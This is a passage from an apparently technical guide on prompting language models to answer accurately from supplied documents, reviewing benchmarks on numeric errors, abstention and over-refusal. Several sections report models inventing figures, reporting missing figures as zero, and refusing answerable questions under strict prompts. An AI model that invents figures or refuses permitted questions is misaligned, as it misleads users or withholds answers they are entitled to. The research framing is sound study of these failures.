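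The quotation rule is meant to guard against figures from the wrong period or subject. A row quoted without its heading, such as "Revenue 46.8 41.2", doesn't show which period each figure covers, so the rule also requires the heading. When an answer takes dozens of figures from one table, quoting the headings once is enough.

The calculation rule exposes wrong formulas and faulty arithmetic. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, has a separate category for answers that start from correct values but use the wrong formula or make an arithmetic mistake. The utility's supposed growth of 12.0% is one such error, and a reader who sees the working, 5.6 ÷ 46.8, can spot it without knowing the right answer.

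A grader who looks only at the conclusion may miss such errors. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, the model was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It named the right company but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million because it had wrongly added two figures from the documents.

Rounding has to come at the end of a calculation because small changes in the inputs can cause larger errors in the result. Rounding revenue to $41 million and $47 million would put the utility's growth at 14.6% instead of 13.6%. In an example from *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step financial calculations, GPT-5-mini cut 175.5 credits to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, which made the rebate about a dollar too low.

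The order of the working and the result also matters, because a model that writes the result first cannot base it on working it hasn't written yet, and may then produce working to fit. Even when the working comes first, the arithmetic can be wrong. *FinanceReasoning* recommends external calculation tools for this reason, and a developer whose model can use a calculator should tell it to do so.

Written working can also make an invention look respectable. Leung and colleagues asked for the total liabilities of a company called Artistic Creations, which the documents did not give. The model answered:

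$150M − $20M − $50M − $10M + $15M = $85M.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula combines an acquisition, financing, an investment and restructuring costs, which does not give total liabilities. The answer shows its inputs and formula, so only the ban on estimates rules it out. That ban also excludes the staff figure of 352.

A model can also report a missing figure as zero. When Leung and colleagues asked how much another company had raised in December 2018, the retrieved text did not mention any fundraising that month, but the model replied that the company had raised nothing. Some users want an estimate, for instance to plan a budget. A separate field for estimates, with the assumptions listed, would keep them apart from reported figures.

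Under the full clause, a good answer about the utility's growth would read:

> The report gives "Revenue in 2024 was $41.2 million" (P1) and "Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million" (P2). Growth from 2024 to 2025 was (46.8 − 41.2) ÷ 41.2 = 13.6%.

### Tests of prompts about numbers

No published experiment seems to have compared how many wrong figures a model produces with and without a number clause, given the same documents and questions. The four rules are justified mostly by the errors they target. In the closest experiments, models judge numbers in claims that someone else wrote.

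In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took claims from fact-checking sites, paired them with evidence, and altered the numbers. Some alterations made a true claim false, such as changing "12" to "fifteen", while others kept it true, such as changing "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars". Models had to label each claim true or false.

The plain prompt contained only instructions. A second prompt, which Aarnes and Setty call perturbation-aware, added one example of a false claim for each type of alteration. They tested both prompts on two models, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The table gives the results in whole percentages, with the plain prompt first in each cell.

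| Model | Wrong values in words: rejected | Unaltered true claims: accepted | True claims with rounded figures: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 59 → 74 | 84 → 79 | 74 → 59 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 78 → 90 | 86 → 71 | 79 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 → 85 | 83 → 82 | 61 → 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 83 → 87 | 72 → 63 | 68 → 58 |

With the examples, all four configurations caught more wrong values but also rejected more true claims. Verma's stricter prompt for checking legal citations had a similar drawback. Every example in the perturbation-aware prompt was false, which may have biased the models toward finding errors. A prompt that also included examples of acceptable rounding might do better, but Aarnes and Setty did not test one.

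In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) used similar counterexamples with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model caught 78.5% of the claims that alterations had made false, up from 62.8% with the plain prompt, but accepted only 71.5% of those that remained true, down from 84.9%. The comparison is approximate because the plain-prompt scores omit replies in the wrong format.

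With the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B labelled 88.0% of claims correctly when the new figure was within 10% of the original, and 96.7% when it was more than 100% away. So a model used as a checker is more likely to miss a small misquotation than a large one.

In the same study, Aarnes and Setty tested an instruction that more closely resembles a number clause. They asked the model to extract the quantities, put them in the same form and compare them step by step. Accuracy fell when they tried this on a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned on altered claims.

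The test used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor changed a number. Each pair came with a claim that one sentence supported and the other contradicted. *Pair accuracy* is the share of the 5,227 pairs for which the model judged both sentences correctly. Requiring both prevents a model from scoring well by approving every claim that resembles its evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Prompt | Pair accuracy |
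|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 84.25% |
| Altered claims | Plain | 54.45% |
| Altered claims | Extract, normalise and compare | 46.15% |
| Altered claims | Counterexamples | 53.74% |
| Altered claims | Explanation of bounds | 69.16% |
| Altered claims and Wikipedia revisions | Plain | 97.15% |

The fine-tuned model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it accepted "$24.9 million" as evidence for a claim of "more than $25 million". The most successful prompt included the rule that a bound holds only if the value satisfies it, however close the two numbers are. Even that prompt recovered only about half of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

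This is weak evidence against step-by-step instructions in question answering, because the model never followed them. Fine-tuning had taught it to reply with only a verdict of about 15 characters, and it did so under every prompt. The untuned model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each case with the plain prompt. Aarnes and Setty do not report how the untuned model performed on these pairs with the step-by-step instruction, which would have been a more useful test for a developer using an ordinary model.

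The task was also narrower than answering from documents. The model received one sentence, typically of about 26 words, and only had to return true or false. It did not have to find the figure, cite it or write an answer, and the study did not cover tables or unit conversions. All the prompt results in the table come from single runs of one small model.

A developer who asks for inputs and a formula should check that the answers contain them, particularly with a fine-tuned model. An instruction that names a specific mistake may work better than a general procedure, which is why the copying rule mentions "more than" and "at least".

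### Numbers attached to the wrong result

Scientific papers often report dozens of results for the same few variables, so copying a number is easier than keeping track of what it describes. This matters in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, because the analyst needs each result's effect size (a number for the strength of a relationship), the two variables it relates, and the statistical method used to calculate it.

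Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open-weight model, to extract such records from 52 papers in five fields. They scored the records against a reference set compiled by one expert. The models' average F1 score was 0.70 for a study's sample size, but 0.26 for pairs of predictor and outcome, and 0.21 when the models also had to extract the statistical method.

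Tan and D'Souza report an F1 of 0.00 for complete records, which include the effect size and any conditions. They also report that the models found 45% of the complete records in papers with few results, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero. The decline in scores as records become more complex is clearer than the exact score for complete records.

In the tasks on variable pairs, 688 of 4,430 wrong records (15.5%) contained the right two variables but swapped the predictor and the outcome. In the tasks that also required a method, 518 of 2,403 wrong records (21.6%) linked a real pair of variables to the wrong method, effect size or condition. The second count covers only runs in which the model read one paper at a time. Both percentages are shares of the wrong records, so they do not measure how often a model makes these mistakes overall.

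A citation to the paper would not expose such an error, and a citation to the page might not either, because the number does appear there. Quoting the row with its table heading would give the reader a better chance of catching it. Tan and D'Souza's queries did not require quotations, so their study does not show whether requiring them would also reduce the errors.

Their results do support giving a model fewer documents at a time. Across all tasks, Qwen3-VL's average F1 was 0.35 when it processed papers one by one and 0.18 when it received a whole field's papers together. GPT-5.2's average fell less, from 0.28 to 0.24, but it did better on simple facts, such as country and sample size, when it received all the papers together.

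Extraction errors carried over into calculations. The models correctly counted the studies with a sample above 100 in only 20% of cases, although their F1 for the sample sizes themselves was 0.66. More than 60% of the mean sample sizes they calculated were wrong, since leaving out one study is enough to change a mean. When a calculation covers many documents, the listed inputs should name each document so that a reader can see which are missing.

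### Calculating and holding back

A model that calculates well may still invent figures. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied this by having Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, summarize financial text. They compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on financial writing and another also trained on finance questions and calculations. A program flagged any summary with a currency amount that it could not trace to the input.

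The share of flagged summaries was 5.4% for the original model, 82.5% after training on financial writing, and 90.8% after adding the questions and calculations. The abstract gives the last figure as 98%, but the results tables do not support that. One input described a 142% rise in data-centre revenue and contained no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version with calculation training reported revenue of $1.3 billion and data-centre growth of 14%. It also added an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million", which appeared in half of its summaries.

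Li and Liu conclude that the calculation data made invention worse. Their breakdown by type of input gives a more mixed picture:

| Input | Summaries | Original | Financial writing | With questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without amounts | 80 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Company filings, without amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0.0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
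| Company filings, with amounts | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The increase from adding questions and calculations comes entirely from synthetic inputs that contained amounts. The rate fell on excerpts from real filings. The 35.0% for the original model is a false alarm, because the program flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly. The rows for inputs without amounts are more reliable, because any currency amount in those summaries must be invented.

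Li and Liu also checked whether the amount of training could explain the increase. They trained another version only on financial writing, with as many examples as the version with calculations, and the program flagged 64.6% of its summaries. But this version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented content, so comparing against it probably exaggerates the harm done by the added data.

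There is better evidence that calculating accurately and not inventing amounts are separate abilities. On 50 financial calculations, the original model got none within 1% of the right answer, yet it almost never invented an amount in a summary. Training only on calculations raised the share within that margin to 32%. But a model trained on both calculations and financial writing still invented amounts more often than the original. Li and Liu give no calculation scores for this combined model, so the evidence for the two abilities comes partly from different models.

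None of these tests included an instruction against estimates, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a good score on financial calculations doesn't justify leaving out the rule on missing figures. Before choosing a model, a developer can test it on documents with the requested amounts removed and count how often it gives a figure anyway.

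## Getting the model to say that the evidence is insufficient

When a dollar amount is missing from the supplied text, a model can report that it is missing instead of inventing one. The insufficiency clause requires this for any missing fact, not only figures. To comply, the model has to determine whether the text answers the question, which is harder than determining whether it covers the right subject.

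### Relevant text and sufficient text

A passage is relevant if it concerns the subject of the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter property. A question and its supplied text have sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

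The invented utility's staff figure for 2024, for example, is relevant to a question about staff in 2025 but not sufficient to answer it.

The definition allows several steps of reasoning, but the text must support each one. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, a text says that Bob's mother was born in New York, which is not sufficient to tell where Bob was born. It would be sufficient if the text added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In another, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name his country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text also mentions his weekend train ride from Paris to Marseille. Few users would want a model to treat Paris as ambiguous, so a prompt should allow ordinary inferences.

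The definition doesn't refer to the true answer, so a system can assess sufficiency for a live question whose answer nobody knows yet. A context can also be sufficient but wrong. If the utility's report misprinted its revenue, the passage would still be sufficient, and a model that followed the insufficiency clause perfectly would repeat the misprint.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show how easily relevant text can fail to answer a question. Their example asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and a second gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, both passages still concern the film, but they no longer answer the question. They distinguish evidence that leaves out one part of the question from evidence that is on topic but offers no answer. They also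 describe evidence spread over several passages that is sufficient only as a set, which a model that judges passages one at a time will get wrong.

### What models do when the answer is missing

To count wrong answers and abstentions properly, researchers must know which questions lack sufficient context. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, including many contexts that named the right person or place without answering the question. They then wrote a prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro an *automatic rater*, which receives the question and the context but no reference answer. The rater lists the smaller questions needed to reach an answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and answers each one. It then explains its verdict and gives a 1 for sufficient context or a 0 for insufficient.

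The rater matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs with one worked example in the prompt, and on 87% without it. Searching the context for the known answer, which a live system could not do, scored 81%. Joren and colleagues also ran the rater on questions from the public benchmark MuSiQue that the benchmark's creators regarded as answerable. It rated the context as insufficient for 55% of them.

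The next table gives their results for five models on the hand-labelled pairs, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |
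| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |

The main prompt in the study told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:". It did not mention the option of declining, so the models that abstained did so without being told they could. The figures are therefore little help in predicting what an explicit instruction to admit insufficient evidence would achieve.

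The last column shows why a correct answer does not prove that the evidence was sufficient. On larger public benchmarks, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. Some correct answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the context supplied one step and the model supplied the next from memory.

Explicitly telling small models to abstain does not reliably make them do so. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient.

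Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got a very different result with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions under a prompt with an abstention rule. The output format probably helped them abstain, because Setiawan's software forced every reply to include a field with the value "answer" or "abstain", even under the prompt without the rule. Setiawan also removed every passage that held the answer, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' questions needed several passages, only some of which were removed.

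Larger models do better with an instruction to abstain. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote questions about invented companies and people, so that no model could know the answers from training. They told each model to answer from the context and to say when it could not. On 60 questions that called for abstention, GPT-5 was right 90.0% of the time in Japanese and 93.3% in English, Claude Sonnet 4 95.0% and 96.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.0% and 88.3%. These models came out in 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

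### Wording the clause

A fuller version of the constrained prompt's insufficiency clause also covers partial answers and conflicts:

1. Use only the passages. Answer if they state the requested fact or if it follows from what they state. A passage on the same topic is not enough.
2. If the passages answer only part of the question, give that part with its citations. Then write "The evidence does not answer the rest" and name what is missing.
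3. If they answer none of it, write "The evidence does not answer this question", name what is missing and stop. Do not guess. You may mention a related fact if you say how it differs from what the user asked for.
4. If passages give incompatible answers, write "The evidence conflicts" and give each answer with its citation. Do not choose between them unless a passage explains the difference.

We can illustrate the clause by adding a fourth passage to the utility's documents. P4 is a press release that gives revenue in 2025 as $47.3 million.

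| Question | Passages supplied | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What were revenue and staff in 2025? | P1 to P3 | Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million (P2). The evidence does not answer the rest. No passage gives the staff for 2025. |
| What was profit in 2025? | P1 to P3 | The evidence does not answer this question. No passage gives the company's profit or its costs. |
| What was revenue in 2025? | P1 to P4 | The evidence conflicts. The annual report gives $46.8 million (P2) and the press release gives $47.3 million (P4). |

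Naming what is missing makes an abstention useful. The reader of the second answer knows to look for an income statement. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used similar wording to generate training examples. The prompt forbids speculation and asks for two or three sentences that acknowledge the question, explain why the context falls short and say which further sources would resolve it.

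The word "stop" in the third rule matters because a model can declare the evidence insufficient and then answer anyway. Franzone and colleagues tell their LLM judge to classify such a reply as an attempt to answer. One of their examples includes a caveat about the limited context but still concludes that "the answer is likely no", which is probably the part a reader would remember.

The prompt needs a rule on partial answers because models tend to fill in what partial evidence leaves out. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that omit the requested fact with pages that give only the broader family to which the answer belongs. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page omitted the fact, but on only 55.3% when it gave the family. Abstention fell by 27 points for OLMo 2 and 32 points for Granite, two other small models. Only 45.5% to 59.4% of the answers from family-only pages were correct,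 compared with at least 83.7% when the page named the answer. The best reply to a family-only page is to give the family and say that the evidence does not identify the member. *CLADE* reports no test of a prompt with this instruction, so the rule is a reasonable but unproven precaution.

The clause should state what the model must do, not just warn it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested one-line notices that a search tool sends to an agent (a model that decides for itself when to search) when the search finds no answer. On average, the two agents that complied with the notices abstained on 79.5% of unanswerable questions after a bare refusal code, no more than after an empty result list. The rate rose to 83.7% when the notice explained the refusal and to 92.5% when it gave a direct instruction. It was only 29.2% with a soft warning, but in that case the agents could still see the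 retrieved passages, so the wording may not be the main cause. A notice from a tool also differs from a rule at the top of a prompt, but an instruction probably works better than an explanation there too.

### Missing, conflicting and false evidence

Joren and colleagues' definition counts contradictory text as insufficient. But a user has to find another document when evidence is missing, and decide which document to trust when evidence conflicts. The fixed phrases in the clause distinguish the two cases and let a program count each.

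*RefusalBench* (2025) makes the same distinction, with separate codes for missing and contradictory information. The code for missing information is correct in an example where the question is when a woman left for the airport, but the text says only that she left after packing her bags. The code for contradictory information is correct in another, where the text says that a toy is safe for toddlers and then that it is not safe for children under three.

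Two different figures do not always conflict. The utility's revenues of $41.2 million and $46.8 million are for different years, but a model that ignores the years might report a conflict. A careful reader can also resolve some differences in real documents, such as when a later report restates an earlier figure. The fourth rule therefore lets the model choose a figure if a passage explains the difference. A developer who wants the model to always use the newest document has to say so in the prompt and put dates on the passages.

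No wording of the clause protects against a single false passage that nothing else contradicts. Setiawan created such passages by replacing the right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in a text about a singer. Each altered passage went into the prompt with four others that did not contain the answer. Under the explicit abstention rule, the models answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient made little difference.

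Setiawan counts every answer here as a failure. But the rule was to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and by Joren and colleagues' definition the context did contain enough, so a model that answered "Anne Archer" was following its instructions. Comparing each answer with the model's answer without documents cut the rate to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.

### Removing the answer from 331 policy questions

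Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, tested prompts on questions whose answers were missing from the supplied text. They wrote 331 question-and-answer pairs from official material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they removed its own pair and gave GPT-4o some or all of the others. If the pairs don't overlap, the model should always abstain.

The "basic" prompt told the model to answer, cite one fact by number, and write "no citation" if it found no relevant fact. The "conservative" prompt told it to rely strictly on the context, to avoid outside knowledge and unsupported assumptions, and to say "I don't know" if it found no clear answer. It also let the model combine directly related facts. The basic prompt is not a naive prompt, since it already asks for a citation and gives the model a phrase to use when it finds no evidence. The two prompts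 differ in several rules, so the test cannot show which rule mattered.

GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was an abstention and, if not, whether it was correct, partly correct or mostly wrong. Foo and colleagues report percentages, from which the counts follow. With the five most similar pairs in the prompt, the setting they call basic RAG, the basic prompt led to abstention on 40.18% of questions:

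0.4018 × 331 ≈ 133 abstentions, which leaves 331 − 133 = 198 answers.

Of these answers, 29.80% were at least partly correct:

0.2980 × 198 ≈ 59, which leaves 198 − 59 = 139 wrong answers.

The same steps give the other rows of the table. In the last two rows, the search looked for pairs similar to hypothetical answers that a model had written, instead of pairs similar to the question.

| Pairs supplied | Prompt | Abstained | Correct or partly correct | Wrong |
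|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| All remaining pairs | Basic | 88 | 64 | 179 |
| All remaining pairs | Conservative | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Five most similar | Basic | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Five most similar | Conservative | 201 | 43 | 87 |
| Five, by hypothetical answer | Basic | 129 | 46 | 156 |
| Five, by hypothetical answer | Conservative | 199 | 36 | 96 |

With the five most similar pairs, the conservative prompt raised abstention from 40.2% to 60.7%. Wrong answers fell by 37%, from 139 to 87, and correct or partly correct answers fell by 27%, from 59 to 43. The other two settings show the same pattern. The stricter wording hardly made the remaining answers more reliable. With five pairs, about two-thirds of them were still wrong, compared with 70% under the basic prompt.

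The 16 lost answers don't count as errors under the clause. The source fact was missing, so most of the correct answers presumably came from the model's memory, which the conservative prompt forbade it to use. A user who only wanted the right answer would still consider the 16 a loss.

Results from a third prompt suggest that permission to say "I don't know" is not enough. The prompt presented the context as a person's opinions and asked what that person would say. It also instructed the model to stay within those opinions and to admit when it found no relevant one. With the five most similar pairs, the model abstained 127 times, slightly less often than with the basic prompt, and gave 151 wrong answers.

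The effect also varied by subject. The next table gives the counts for the five most similar pairs, with the basic prompt first in each cell.

| Subject | Questions | Abstained | Correct or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 135 | 48 → 78 | 22 → 19 | 65 → 38 |
| Pensions | 112 | 32 → 57 | 24 → 17 | 56 → 38 |
| Driving | 55 | 32 → 46 | 9 → 3 | 14 → 6 |
| Health insurance | 29 | 21 → 20 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 5 |

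The prompt made no difference on the health insurance questions, but 29 questions are too few to tell whether this is due to the subject or to chance. Foo and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Abstention counts are more reliable than the split between right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 disagreed with human labels on whether a response was an abstention in 4 of 338 cases, but its accuracy on correctness was 86%. However, its instructions listed "no citation" as an example of an abstention. A response that answered from memory and then added "no citation", as the basic prompt allowed, could therefore have been counted as either an abstention or an answer.

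The method also depends on the pairs being distinct. Foo and colleagues filtered out pairs with similar wording or meaning, using a stricter threshold for pensions because many of the questions there were rephrasings of one another. They did not report checking whether the remaining pairs could still answer each question, so the text may have supported some answers.

### Testing both kinds of question

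No question in *Know Or Not* can be answered from the evidence provided, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would get a perfect score. The test therefore cannot detect over-refusal. We cannot tell from its results whether the conservative prompt made GPT-4o better at noticing missing evidence or made it abstain more often on everything.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Qwen3-14B wrongly answered fewer of the insufficient ones than Qwen3-32B (122 against 146), but it refused more of the answerable ones (81 against 35) and made more errors in total (203 against 181). Itai and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4, the best of their models at abstaining, also abstained unnecessarily most often.

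*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) goes further by testing each question with four versions of the evidence. Its 40 questions come from SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The first version contains the supporting passage, and the second, "noisy" version adds unrelated passages to it. The third contains only unrelated passages. The fourth contains the supporting passage and one that contradicts it. For example, for a question about the year of the Sichuan earthquake, the supporting passage gives 2008 and the contradictory one gives 2010. The model should answer with a citation in the first two cases, abstain in the third and flag a conflict in the fourth.

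Deswal compared two prompts on three models, using the same documents and output format. The plain prompt already asked for citations and allowed the model to abstain or flag a conflict. The other prompt added only an instruction to classify the evidence as answerable, insufficient or conflicting before choosing an action. The table converts the published rates to counts.

| Model | Prompt | Abstained on missing evidence, of 40 | Flagged conflict, of 40 | Correct answers, of 80 | All four versions right, of 40 |
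|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 40 | 32 | 59 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Classify first | 8 | 36 | 59 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 40 | 28 | 56 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 36 | 9 | 68 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 40 | 38 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 40 | 38 | 73 | 35 |

The extra instruction seriously harmed the two small models. Qwen's correct abstentions fell from 40 to 8, and in most of the other 32 cases it reported a conflict when evidence was only missing. That is less dangerous than a false answer, but it would send a user looking for a disagreement that does not exist. Llama answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it also answered 31 of the 40 conflicting cases instead of flagging them, up from 11. Gemini's results barely changed.

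Classifying first may have failed to help because the models chose a label without writing out any additional reasoning. The average number of tokens per case rose by only 8 for Qwen and 12 for Llama, and the longer prompt must account for some of that. Joren and colleagues' rater also classifies evidence, but it works through a list of smaller questions first. A developer who wants a classification step should probably require reasoning before the label and test that step on the model that will use it.

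Both prompts allowed abstention, so the experiment does not measure what an insufficiency clause adds to a naive prompt. It does show that a sensible-sounding addition can make a good prompt worse. Qwen's confusion is visible in the results only because Deswal counted missing and conflicting evidence separately instead of combining them into one count of non-answers.

### The passages that fool models most

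*EviScope*'s plain prompt got perfect scores for abstention because the test was easy. After the supporting passages were removed, the earthquake question had only passages on unrelated subjects, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A search engine rarely fails so obviously, because it returns the closest text it can find, which is often about the right subject.

Franzone and colleagues tested models on 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they removed the supporting passage and all others from the same part of the source book, then filled the context with ten other passages, chosen by one of five methods. Four open-weight models, from 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered each question using only that context, which gave 400 responses per method.

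| How the researchers chose the passages | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, an older method of comparing word meanings | 90.0% |
| Contriever, a neural search model | 76.8% |
| BM25, a search based on shared words | 74.0% |
| Nomic, a newer neural search model | 73.8% |

The models failed to refuse in 5% of cases when given random passages and in 26% when given passages retrieved by Nomic. The classification of responses as refusals is reliable, since four LLM judges agreed on it almost perfectly. But some of the failures may not have been errors. After one part of the book was removed, another part might still answer the question, and a good search method is the most likely to find it.

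Testing the clause with random passages will therefore overstate how well it works. A better test removes the passage that contains the answer and replaces it with the next-best results from the system's own search. Someone should then read those results to check that they do not answer the question.

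## How strict instructions cost correct answers

An instruction to admit insufficient evidence can also lead a model to refuse questions it could answer from the evidence. Foo and colleagues' test could not detect this over-refusal. It is easy to miss in daily use too, because a refusal looks careful and gives the reader no false statement to check.

Strict instructions can lead a model to miss an answer even when it is in the prompt. *LAKEQUEST* (Solodko, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that received a table of textbook references, along with four other tables as distractions. The model was asked which reference mentioned the drug lorazepam and whether it included an ISBN. The table listed a text called "Lorazepam" as reference T385, with no ISBN, but the model replied that no citation mentioning lorazepam appeared in the text.

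Training a model to abstain can also make it decline many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions, includes a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Models without such training attempted at least 78.7%.

The model refused 395 answerable questions. The other models averaged 65.7% accuracy on those questions and 68.5% on all the answerable ones, so the refused questions were only slightly harder than average. Because a selective model would refuse mainly hard questions, this suggests that the model had mostly become more reluctant to answer and only slightly better at choosing when to.

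Weak models over-refuse too. Among the models Itai and colleagues tested, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the second-highest over-refusal rate (0.213), after Claude Sonnet 4 (0.259). The researchers suggest that weaker models may abstain when unsure how to answer.

### Adding "Don't make it up" to a prompt

*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) measures how much one such instruction reduces correct answers. The researchers summarized Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels about two million tokens long, to fit the context windows of four models, and planted invented facts that the models could not know from training. Of the 30 questions in each quiz, ten asked for a planted fact as stated, ten required an inference from the planted facts, and ten had no answer in the text.

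The standard prompt told the model to look for the answer in the story and, if the story did not state it, to give the most logical answer that clearly followed from the text. The strict prompt was the same except for one added rule. It required the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer. It also prohibited any inference beyond the text and ended with "Don't make it up".

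The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text filled each model's context window. Each cell lists the result for the standard prompt first. Faithfulness is the score on the unanswerable questions, where the model should not invent an answer.

| Model | Window, in tokens | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
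| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |

The rule made a large difference only to ChatGPT-5-mini, which invented far fewer answers but scored 17 points lower on stated facts and 20 points lower on inferences. Gemini and Claude hardly changed, and both still invented answers to many of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek became slightly more faithful and lost almost no correct answers. A developer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on another, or that it will lose the same number of correct answers.

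The loss of correct answers also depended on the length of the text. Averaged over ten lengths, from a tenth of the window to all of it, ChatGPT-5-mini's score on stated facts fell by only 6.1 points, from 96.4% to 90.3%, while its faithfulness rose by 15.7 points, nearly as much as at full length. The heaviest losses came when the text filled more than 60% of the window and the facts were in the middle or later. The model was probably less certain about what it had read there, and the strict rule allowed it to answer that the evidence was insufficient. Supplying less text might therefore keep most of the gain in faithfulness with about a third of the loss in correct answers.

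These figures are less precise than they look, because the 100 answers behind each score at full length come from only ten quizzes, each answered in a single reply. The model could have lost the 17 points by refusing every question in just two quizzes. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the loss to refusals, but their scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers. They also tested fast, inexpensive models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

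### How refusing everything can pass for faithfulness

A model that refused all 30 questions would score 100% for faithfulness, a problem that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call *faithfulness masking*.

The second experiment used ten planted sentences, scattered through the full-length text in nine different patterns, with one quiz per pattern and prompt. In one pattern, most of the sentences were near the middle. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 60% on stated facts, 60% on inferences and 80% for faithfulness. With the strict prompt, it scored 0% on both facts and inferences but 100% for faithfulness, so someone looking only at faithfulness would conclude that the strict prompt had fixed the problem.

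Strict wording did not cause every low score. In a pattern with an even tighter cluster in the middle, the model scored 0%, 0% and 100% with both prompts. Across all nine patterns, its average on stated facts fell from 72% to 49% with the strict prompt, while faithfulness rose from 70% to 91%. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the score on answerable questions, as in Deswal's test.

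### True evidence about the wrong year

In the Balzac quizzes, an unanswerable question simply had no answer in the text. The insufficiency clause is harder to follow when the text contains out-of-scope evidence, such as the invented utility's 2024 staff figure for a question about 2025. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions, 400 of them about minimum wages in American states. The fifth option was always "Insufficient information".

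One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997. The right answer is $4.25. Three one-sentence passages go with it:

- The correct passage gives $4.25 for January 1, 1997.
- The out-of-scope passage gives $5.15 for January 1, 1998, which is true but a year too late.
- The false passage gives $5.15 for January 1, 1997.

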